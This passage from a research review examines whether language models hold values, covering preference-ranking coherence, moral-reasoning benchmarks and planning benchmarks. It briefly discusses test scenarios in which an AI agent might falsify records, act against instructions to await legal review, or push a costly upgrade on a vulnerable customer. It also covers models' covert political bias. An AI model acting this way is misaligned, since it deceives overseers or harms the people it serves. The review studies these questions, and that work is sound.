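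When models compared two tiers of the same ladder, they preferred the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then compared each tier with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, using 20 trials per comparison. A coherent model should choose the ladder outcome at least as often each time it improves. But the win rate rose or stayed level through all seven tiers in only 59.5 per cent of cases, averaged over 16 model configurations. For example, when the alternative was saving one alligator from death, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the happiness outcome less often at the fourth tier than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

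This test is demanding because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps were equally and independently likely to go wrong, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 92 per cent of steps went the right way. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and also report less strict measures. On average, the best-fitting curve without dips explained 93 per cent of the variation in win rates, and a statistical test found a reliable upward trend in 77 per cent of cases. The tiers also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models clearly respond to improvements, but not consistently at every step.

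Sampling noise probably explains few of the dips, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word every time. The 20 trials per tier were therefore close to ten copies of the same answer for each order of the options. If the trials had been independent, noise would have been a serious problem, because the observed win rate would fall nearly one time in three even if the true chance of choosing the ladder outcome rose from 50 to 55 per cent.

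Temperature 0 also exaggerates small differences. Suppose that a model's underlying chance of choosing the ladder outcome is 51 per cent at one tier and 49 per cent at the next, whichever option comes first. At temperature 0, its win rate would drop from 100 per cent to zero. Ajayi and colleagues observe that models mostly made decisive choices, with win rates near 0 or 1, but this setting would produce such win rates even from very weak preferences. The paper describes two further checks for noise, one based on resampling and one on confidence intervals, and doesn't report the results of either. Because both checks treat the 20 trials as independent, they wouldn't show whether the preferences are strong or weak, whereas comparing the models' underlying probabilities from tier to tier would.

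The pass rate can also make a model look better than it is. If a model chooses the alligator over every tier of happiness, the win rate for happiness is zero at every tier, which counts as a pass because the rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80.1 per cent) but the lowest share of cases with a reliable upward trend (58.0 per cent), and its average curve was notably flat. Some of its passes probably came from comparisons in which one side always won.

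A dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model has contradictory preferences, either. Someone torn between two jobs may remain torn after the first employer offers a slightly higher salary. Forced to choose before and after the offer, she might pick the first job and then the second, without thinking that the raise made the first job worse. Likewise, a model may have no settled view about happiness and alligators, and its forced choices could then form a cycle even though it doesn't have cyclic preferences. The lack of a settled view would still count against describing the model with a single complete ranking.

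The ladder results are compatible with the very low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes picked at random, such as a kayak, an asteroid impact and a fall in poverty, usually lie far apart in the ranking, so a model can avoid a cycle with only a rough ranking. Neighbouring tiers of a ladder are close together by design. Models' rankings seem fairly stable for outcomes that are far apart in value and much less stable for outcomes that are close.

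Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1 per cent for the larger Mini and 41.3 per cent for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered the rate for GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The size comparison covers only one family of models, and the smaller ones may have learned from the larger, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale.

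### Testing for a single moral ranking

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested moral choices for cycles without averaging them first. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say which of two wrongdoings was worse. Each was described in one sentence and violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical wellbeing. The researchers read the models' probabilities for the two answers directly, which avoided sampling noise.

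Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers took the descriptions from an earlier study, grouped them into six levels of severity and presented all 21 pairs at each level in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They then applied three standards:

| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with the higher-ranked violation at least 50% likely in every pair | 36 of 60 |
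| One ranking, with the higher-ranked violation at least 90% likely in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

The last standard can be stricter than the first, although it may look the most lenient. Suppose a model always judges x worse than y, and y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time. The ranking x, y, z meets the 50 per cent standard. But no mixture of rankings could produce these choices, because any ranking that makes x worse than y and y worse than z also makes x worse than z.

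Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable structure. Still, 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. If the model's favoured answer in each of the 21 pairs were a coin flip, a single ranking would fit only about one set in 400. The result is also closer to that of Mazeika and colleagues than it looks. Seven principles make 35 triples, and one cycle among them is enough for a set to fail. If 1 per cent of triples formed cycles, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of sets would fail, compared with the 40 per cent that did. (Cycles that share a pair aren't independent, so this is only a rough comparison.)

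Presentation order is more troubling. When the researchers swapped the two options in every pair, the ranking or its violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked harm to people's physical wellbeing as the worst violation with the options in their original order, but second from the bottom with them reversed. People show order effects in moral judgement too, but anyone who saw only one of Grok's rankings would be badly misled about the other.

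Averaging removed most of this instability. After the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, a single ranking fitted four of the five models. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Wasson and colleagues call this an "aggregation artifact", meaning that averaging created the ranking.

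That may be too harsh, because averaging over both orders can cancel a model's bias towards whichever option comes first and reveal a weaker preference, as Mazeika and colleagues intended. But Wasson and colleagues averaged over the six severity levels at the same time, so their result doesn't separate the effect of cancelling this bias from the effect of mixing different stories. The shared ranking may also reflect severity more than principle, since human raters judged the examples of physical harm more severe than those of disloyalty at every level. A better test would be whether the average ranking predicts choices about new stories. If it does, it captures a real tendency, even if the model often departs from it in individual cases.

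### Do the rankings predict open-ended behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues also compared utilities with models' open-ended answers. For example, they asked models which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the rankings aren't just a product of the two-option format, because the models had many paintings to choose from. But in both tasks, the model picks a favourite in a described situation. A model that associates the museum with one famous painting might name it in both, without having any tendency to protect paintings.

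Three of Mazeika's co-authors later worked with other researchers on *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studies a more practical kind of behaviour. They call it covert political bias when a model takes no open position but treats matching requests from the left and right differently. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a more qualified critique.

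They then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to give equally helpful and evenly worded replies to such requests. The training used about 1,000 prompts and did not target the model's exchange rates between lives. Yet the distance of those rates from equality fell by between a quarter and two thirds for race, religion, political orientation and public figures.

This is some of the best evidence for the defenders of forced-choice rankings. If the rankings had nothing to do with how a model writes, training on its writing would probably not change them. But the experiment changed the model's behaviour and then measured its rankings, whereas the usual claim is that rankings predict behaviour. The dashboard cites the paper on how hidden preferences "can resurface as downstream political manipulation". A direct test of that claim would get many models to rank political figures, then check whether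 each model's ranking predicts whom it treats more favourably in free text. The training may also have taught Qwen a general rule, such as "treat groups alike", which it then applied to both tasks. That rule could itself count as a value, though a much simpler one than a detailed ranking of lives.

### Does a good fit amount to having values?

A utility function, which assigns a number to each option, can represent any choices among a finite set of options if the choices are complete and free of cycles, whatever produced them. Ajayi and colleagues therefore agree with philosophers who argue that such representations are easy to obtain, and they look for values that extend to new choices.

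Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that to have beliefs and desires is largely to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain. We say a friend loves music because that explains her concert tickets, her savings and her moods, not because anyone has found it in her brain. By this standard, a language model has values if attributing values to it explains and predicts its behaviour well, and better than rival descriptions do. It doesn't matter that the model learned by predicting text, or that its preferences are sometimes inconsistent, since people's are too.

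An interpretationist can therefore sympathize with the project of Mazeika and colleagues, but would need more than a good fit to forced choices to conclude that a model has values. A rival description is that the model writes whatever a helpful assistant would be likely to say. For most of the 500 outcomes, this description predicts the same choices as a utility function. The two descriptions differ on whether the supposed value also affects what the model does when it isn't asked about it, such as how thoroughly it completes a task for a company it ranks low. Interpretationists also treat having values as a matter of degree. We might say that a model values human happiness, because it reliably prefers more of it, but deny that it has any definite view on how much happiness an alligator's life is worth.

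Other philosophers and researchers think the values belong to a character that the model plays. Murray Shanahan and his colleagues set out this view in 2023. In their account, a language model has learned from the writing of a huge number of people and can continue a conversation in the voice of many characters, including the helpful assistant.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, such as Joe Biden, and then measured its utilities in the usual way. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same network can therefore produce very different rankings, and we wouldn't say that all of them are its own. The dashboard's prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", also assigns a character, though a vaguer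 and more familiar one. The dashboard's rankings are therefore safer to read as the assistant's than as the model's "OWN" in any deeper sense.

The slides for *Incoherent Values?* present further support from the base version of GLM-4.5, which developers had not yet trained to play an assistant. It passed the ladder test in only 10.1 per cent of cases, as one might expect from a mixture of many characters. But the researchers scored this model on its probabilities rather than its written answers, so tiny dips may have counted as failures. Its choices still showed a reliable upward trend in 87 per cent of cases, so the low pass rate is weak evidence of a mixture.

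The rankings can still be useful if the persona account is right. Developers train a chatbot to play much the same character in nearly every conversation, and Ajayi and colleagues cite research that links such characters to stable patterns inside the network. If the assistant character's preferences are steady, an interpretationist can credit it with values, and most users will only encounter that character. Whether the values belong to the character or to the network as a whole matters when a system prompt, a long conversation or a deliberate attack changes the character. The values should change too if they belong to the character, but if they belong to the network, some preferences should persist across characters, even when nothing in the characters' descriptions calls for them.

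## Does passing a moral test show moral competence?

Language models give good answers to many moral questions. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), readers rated a model's moral evaluations higher than those written by people, although they could tell which were which. Such results show what a model can say about a moral question, but they are weaker evidence that it reached its answer for good reasons, and weaker still that it would act on that answer.

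### From verdicts to reasons

Early benchmarks scored models' moral verdicts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of text scenarios about justice, wellbeing, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. A model does well if it predicts the judgement most people would make. The researchers made the modest claim that ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of basic moral concepts. But a matching verdict doesn't reveal the model's reasons, and many dilemmas have no verdict that everyone accepts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations still concentrate on whether models match human judgements.

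*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning instead. It has 1,000 dilemmas, some taken from AIRiskDilemmas, which Chiu and colleagues had used to rank models' values. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria and weighted each from −3 to +3.

Suppose an AI research agent could get scarce medicine for sick children by bending the reporting rules. A simplified rubric for advice to the agent might give 3 points for mentioning who else needs the medicine, 2 for explaining how honesty weighs against the children's health, and −3 for advising the agent to falsify records. If avoiding the bad advice counts as 3 points, an answer that does so and mentions the other patients but skips the weighing gets 6 of 8 points, or 75 out of 100, whatever else it recommends.

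To check that the rubrics don't favour one conclusion, two groups of expert philosophers wrote reasoning for opposite conclusions on 30 of the cases. A language model marked their texts, as it marks the models' answers. The high-quality texts on the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference easily explained by chance. The rubrics are also demanding, since even these texts earned only slightly more than half the marks.

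On average, the reasoning of 14 models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each model; its text gives somewhat lower ones.) Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because an answer that recommends nothing satisfies every criterion that only forbids something. The uncorrected score also partly measures how much a model writes. In five model families, the largest model did not score highest, apparently because smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning. After a correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five.

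### Performance and competence

A good score on a rubric doesn't show why the model gave its answer. In February 2026, Julia Haas and ten co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, the paper's central distinction is between moral performance and moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The researchers expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason may well fail when the case changes.

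Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing moral competence. One is the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises as a model imitating the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may be memorised. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases in which imitation leads to the wrong answer.

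One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. This could happen if a couple can't conceive and uses sperm from the husband's father. The husband would then raise the child as its father but be its half-brother by descent. Most texts about such family relationships concern incest, so a model that relies on association might condemn the couple for incest, although no relatives have had sex. A competent model's answer would address relevant questions, such as whether everyone consented freely and what the child will be told.

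Another obstacle is that whether an act is wrong can depend on many details. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The researchers propose varying many such details within each case, both relevant and irrelevant, and repeating the questions in several wordings and formats.

They don't think a clever test can remove the third obstacle, pluralism, because moral norms differ between cultures and fields of life. They suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. *MoReBench* takes a small step towards this with 150 cases that models must analyse according to a named moral theory. Models satisfied about 65 per cent of the criteria under Kant's and Bentham's theories, but 58 per cent under Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 per cent under David Gauthier's contractarianism. All the theories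 are Western, however, so a model could master them and still misjudge a case by, say, Confucian standards.

### The case for competence

May doubts that current systems have moral competence. Seth Lazar, a co-author of *Beyond Verdicts*, has since taken part in two studies with more optimistic findings about some components of that competence.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underrates models because the experts and the models did different tasks. The experts wrote rubrics listing everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote a single analysis, which needn't mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics for 100 of the cases, and used the benchmark's own automated judge to check how much of each human rubric the model's rubric covered.

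| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score of the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

On this evidence, models have learned about many considerations that they leave out of their answers. But the small models did surprisingly well. Either even a model with 3 billion parameters has most of the relevant moral knowledge, or general criteria such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" account for much of any rubric. Scoring responses to one dilemma with the rubric for another would help to distinguish these explanations. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher covers independently.

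Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only one side had listed. The models had 2.26 times as many as the experts, even in 100 cases chosen to favour the experts. Most of the difference came from considerations about practical wisdom and humility, such as framing the dilemma fairly or separating facts from assumptions. The counts were close for consequences, duties and roles taken together, with 1,448 from the models and 1,330 from the experts. Zhu and Lazar concede that some philosophers wouldn't count advice on how to reason as a moral consideration.

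Finally, they attribute some of the low scores to the rubrics. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 rated many criteria as too specific. Some also combined two demands, such as a solution that is "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, a process that changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

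This is good evidence that the original scores depended heavily on how experts had phrased the criteria. It's weaker evidence that models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy. Under the new rubrics, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2 and about level with GPT-5.4 at 89.9. One check would be to rescore the deliberately poor texts that experts wrote for *MoReBench*. If those also rose to near 90, the new rubrics would be too lenient to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

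The other study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tested a narrower ability, picking out what matters morally in a cluttered description. Its benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 wrote about concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first as written and then with added noise, which was an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or somebody's old conversation with a chatbot. A model that responds to what matters morally should list much the same features each time.

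The researchers compared the lists with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings get similar vectors. Average similarity between the clean and noisy versions was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. For a baseline, they compared each model's lists for unrelated cases, which had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69. A ninth model, with only 0.5 billion parameters, fell to about this baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

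The noise often changed how many features a model listed, which Kilov and colleagues interpret as a change in format, not content. But an average similarity score can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine reappear in the noisy version with a similarity of 0.87, while the tenth is missing and its nearest match scores 0.60. The average is still 0.84, even if the missing feature is the one that should decide the case. The scores would also be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between two runs on the same clean case, which would give a ceiling for comparison. The researchers also point out that a model giving the same generic answer to every case would look perfectly stable.

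### The case against

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without learning the reasoning itself. They call this "moral ventriloquism". They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had other language models sort more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages to rules and other people's expectations, and those at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 per cent in people.

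This shows that models readily produce high-minded language, but not that they do so without moral reasoning. There is no reason to expect a model trained on adults' writing to pass through the stages of moral development that children do. Answers at the highest stages also resemble those that developers reward in training, so the researchers acknowledge that their argument may be circular.

Whether the models' reasons match their choices matters more. Overall they did, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Kasat and colleagues call strong. Only some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices typical of a lower stage. Even that mismatch is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. In one dilemma, a man named Heinz could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and a person at any stage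 might approve or disapprove of the theft.

A training experiment gives clearer evidence that a model's skill at moral argument can differ from its skill at moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma 4 4B to argue better about 156 dilemmas from classic literature. They used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both duties in a dilemma. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and judged them in pairs, and the training then made arguments like the winners more likely. The researchers tested the model's moral judgement on other benchmarks before and after training.

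| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with both parties to a conflict when each tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more than twice as consistent under reordering and hedged much less. Its judgement did not improve, and it became slightly more willing to accept whatever premises the user supplied. The losses are small and come from a single run of each version of the training on one small model, although the overall pattern appeared in all three versions. Picking the moral of a fable also partly tests reading.

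Still, the results show that training can raise consistency without improving judgement. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt had a more extreme effect without any training. The order of the options then changed the verdict in only 2.1 per cent of cases, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent, although it sided with both parties less often, at 26.8 per cent. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on the standard reliability check and end up with a worse adviser.

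Libert and colleagues tested how models acted in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five wordings of each situation at five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times on nine models. At a single level of severity, changing only the wording changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three jobs. That is the largest difference in 135 such comparisons, so it isn't typical, and three jobs are a small sample. But the morally relevant features don't determine the action in cases where the wording can.

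### Does the facsimile argument also apply to people?

People also imitate. Children learn to say that lying is wrong long before they can explain why, and adults often repeat reasons they have heard. Psychologists still test people's moral competence with fairly little material. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, which consists of two dilemmas with 12 statements about each. The facsimile argument is too strong if it treats the mere possibility of imitation as enough to dismiss a good performance. We would then have to dismiss these human results as well, and no model could ever show moral competence, since every further good answer might also be imitation.

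A more modest version survives. A good answer supports competence only to the extent that an imitator would have been less likely to give it. Suppose a competent model passes a test on a famous dilemma 90 per cent of the time and an imitator 80 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is competent by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which is hardly worth having. On a new case with a misleading surface, the imitator might pass only 30 per cent of the time. Each pass then triples the odds, and three independent passes multiply them by 27. (These figures are invented.)

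We can be more suspicious of models than of people when they pass a moral test, without applying a double standard, because a model has probably read the famous dilemmas and a great deal of commentary on them, and most people haven't. A philosophy student who has read the same commentary deserves similar suspicion, which is one reason examiners set unseen questions.

A model's answers to many new cases, each in several versions, could come closest to settling the question. Suppose a model's answer is that a surgeon mustn't operate because the patient has refused. That answer should change if the patient consents, but not if the operation moves from Monday to Tuesday. If the patient refused only because someone had lied about the risks, the model should give the refusal less weight. A model that failed on such variations while doing well on famous dilemmas would look like an imitator. If it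 handled hundreds of them correctly, including unfamiliar combinations, it would be responding to morally relevant considerations, and the claim that it was imitating would no longer lead us to expect different answers.

The optimistic evidence covers only half of this pattern, because MORPH-1K varies only morally irrelevant details. Libert and colleagues vary both relevant and irrelevant details, and the models they tested did badly, but their cases were choices between two defensible actions. A large test that varies both kinds of detail in cases with clearer answers would be more informative than more tests based on expert rubrics.

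### Knowing what is right and doing it

Even a perfect score on such a test would mainly show that a model has a capability, whereas a value is a tendency to act in a certain way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but a model can have that ability without using it. Moral sensitivity is useful even to a manipulator, who needs to know what the victim cares about.

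Most moral benchmarks can't show what a model tends to do, because they ask a moral question and score the answer. In ordinary work, there may be a moral question that nobody mentions. Libert and colleagues simulated another job, in which a support agent is told to suggest better-suited plans to customers. The agent is helping a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. At the highest price level, the upgrade costs half the customer's monthly pension.

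A researcher could give a model this situation twice, asking it once to list the morally relevant features and once to do the job. If the model lists the customer's confusion and small budget and still recommends the upgrade, it can identify what matters but gives it little weight. Another model might write a poor list and still not recommend the upgrade, however the researcher words the situation and whatever the agent stands to gain. That model would score worse on a moral benchmark, but we would have more reason to say it values the customer's interests.

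## What does a high planning score show?

A high planning score shows that a model can reach a goal someone gives it, at least on problems like those in the test. The best language models can now do this, although a few years ago most failed even small problems. But the score doesn't show which goals a model would pursue if it had a choice, so it provides little evidence about the model's values.

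### The same problem with and without its names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems from the field of automated planning. Each action in these problems has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The most familiar example is Blocksworld, in which a hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another or unstack it.

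The earlier example with three blocks, in which C starts on top of A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, is a Blocksworld problem. Unstacking C from A has three preconditions: the hand is empty, C is on A, and nothing is on C. Afterwards the hand holds C, and A has nothing on it. Each of the three moves in the shortest plan takes two such actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
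4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order matters. If the model stacked A on B first, it couldn't pick up B without taking A off again.

Every name in the problem can be replaced with a meaningless one. The blocks C, A and B become k7, m2 and w9, "unstack" becomes "dax", "is on" becomes "vor", "has nothing on it" becomes "plim", and "the hand is empty" becomes "tegg". The first action, "dax k7 m2", now requires "vor k7 m2", "plim k7" and "tegg" to be true. Valmeekam and colleagues used two kinds of renaming, one with random strings and one with ordinary but misleading words.

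The two versions have the same solutions, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both because it uses only the rules. A language model might do worse on the renamed version, because it was trained on many Blocksworld solutions and may produce a plausible plan by recalling how people talk about blocks. The renaming is meant to separate this kind of recall from applying the rules.

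The renamed version of Blocksworld is an imperfect test of planning. People would also make more mistakes with made-up words like "plim" and "tegg" than with blocks and hands, so a lower score on the renamed version shows that a model was using the meanings of the words, but doesn't show that it was unable to plan. And a model that does well on the renamed version may have recognised Blocksworld from the structure of the rules.

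### How the scores rose

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 and an earlier model, and concluded that both fell well short on many planning skills, including writing a valid plan. Renaming made their performance worse. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, solved 24 per cent of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems and none of the renamed ones. These problems have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

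The most thorough evidence that this has changed comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a paper that they later revised to include newer models. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, such as scheduling a lift, pushing boxes through a maze and making sandwiches for children with allergies. To reduce the risk that models had seen the problems before, they generated 45 new tasks for each domain. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

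| System | Standard names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best conventional planner is small and depends on the choice of domains. The model solved more tasks than any of the three conventional planners in four domains and fewer than the best of them in the other four. In the planetary rover domain, it solved 16 tasks, while one planner solved 34. The planners also had only one processor core and 30 minutes per task, while the language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. But there is no longer much doubt that language models can solve some hard planning problems.

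Recall doesn't seem to explain the result either. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed tasks and found that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. It never recognised the other four. If recognition were responsible for its success, renaming should have hurt it more in the domains it didn't recognise. Yet the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. (With one attempt per task, some of this is chance. Gemini 3 Pro even solved four more Blocksworld tasks after the renaming than before.)

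The revised paper reports that the largest Blocksworld task in the set had 477 blocks and that the longest Blocksworld plan a conventional planner found had 1,194 steps. Other researchers have instead quoted these figures as achievements of language models. The longest plan the paper reports from a language model is still impressive. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift.

PlanBench has become too easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since updated to cover newer models) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help from a planner, solved 97 to 99 per cent of the problems in four PlanBench domains, two of which used misleading or meaningless names.

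### Valid plans and short plans

A valid plan can be wasteful. In one of PlanBench's examples, GPT-4 took six steps to solve a problem that needed four, and this counted as a success. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked how close Gemini 3 Pro comes to the shortest plan. They built Blocksworld problems in which the model has to dig several target blocks out of separate towers and stack them up. The bottom target already stands on the table, so the smallest possible number of actions is

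C = 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) + 2(n − 1),

where n is the number of target blocks and d is the number of blocks on top of each. Every covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and every target except the bottom one takes two to move onto the new tower. In the simplest problem of one series, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

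According to the abstract, models follow this optimum with "near-perfect precision", and Gemini found the shortest plans for some problems with over 100 targets. But across the whole series, which went up to 220 targets, it solved about 58 per cent of the problems and found the shortest plan for 21 per cent, so a little over a third of its valid plans were optimal. With two targets in each tower, it still solved about 58 per cent but found the shortest plan for only 10 per cent, and its plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary.

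Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model has learned an efficient procedure for separate towers and uses a cruder one when targets interfere with each other. That seems plausible, and it limits what the score shows, because clearing one tower after another takes a long time and a good memory but doesn't require the model to weigh many alternatives. They also rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. The model still found some very long optimal plans, although it began to fail on smaller problems than before.

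### Why low scores can mislead

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It used four puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy collapsed to zero, which the paper interpreted as a basic limit on their reasoning.

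Several critics replied, among them Alex Lawsen, who pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three, so a model that reasoned perfectly would have scored zero on those puzzles.

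Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers the test required. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution would need about 330,000 tokens, several times more than the test allowed. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write it.

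The length limit doesn't explain every failure, because ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens and some models failed even at that size. But a small, constant error rate could produce those failures without any sudden breakdown in reasoning. If a model made each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would complete the ten-disk puzzle 36 per cent of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle practically never. Whatever its cause, the failure still matters to somebody who needs a thousand correct moves in a row.

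Bohnet and colleagues found a similar pattern in Blocksworld. Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, and most of its failures came in its longest pieces of reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro reach a limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some renamed tasks. At 47 tokens per step, that limit would allow about 1,400 steps.

The set-up of a test can also produce a low score on short problems. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 on its own solved between 7 and 49 per cent of the problems in each of the four PlanBench domains, averaging 28 per cent. GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model from the same company, averaged 77 per cent. The newer model is probably not that much worse at planning. It may have done less reasoning before answering, or presented its plans in a form that the scorer rejected. The scorer was a language model that judged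 whether each plan matched a reference answer, so it may also have rejected some valid plans that differed from the reference. Anyone who saw only GPT-5.4's score would have underestimated what models of its generation can do.

### What training on planning problems changes

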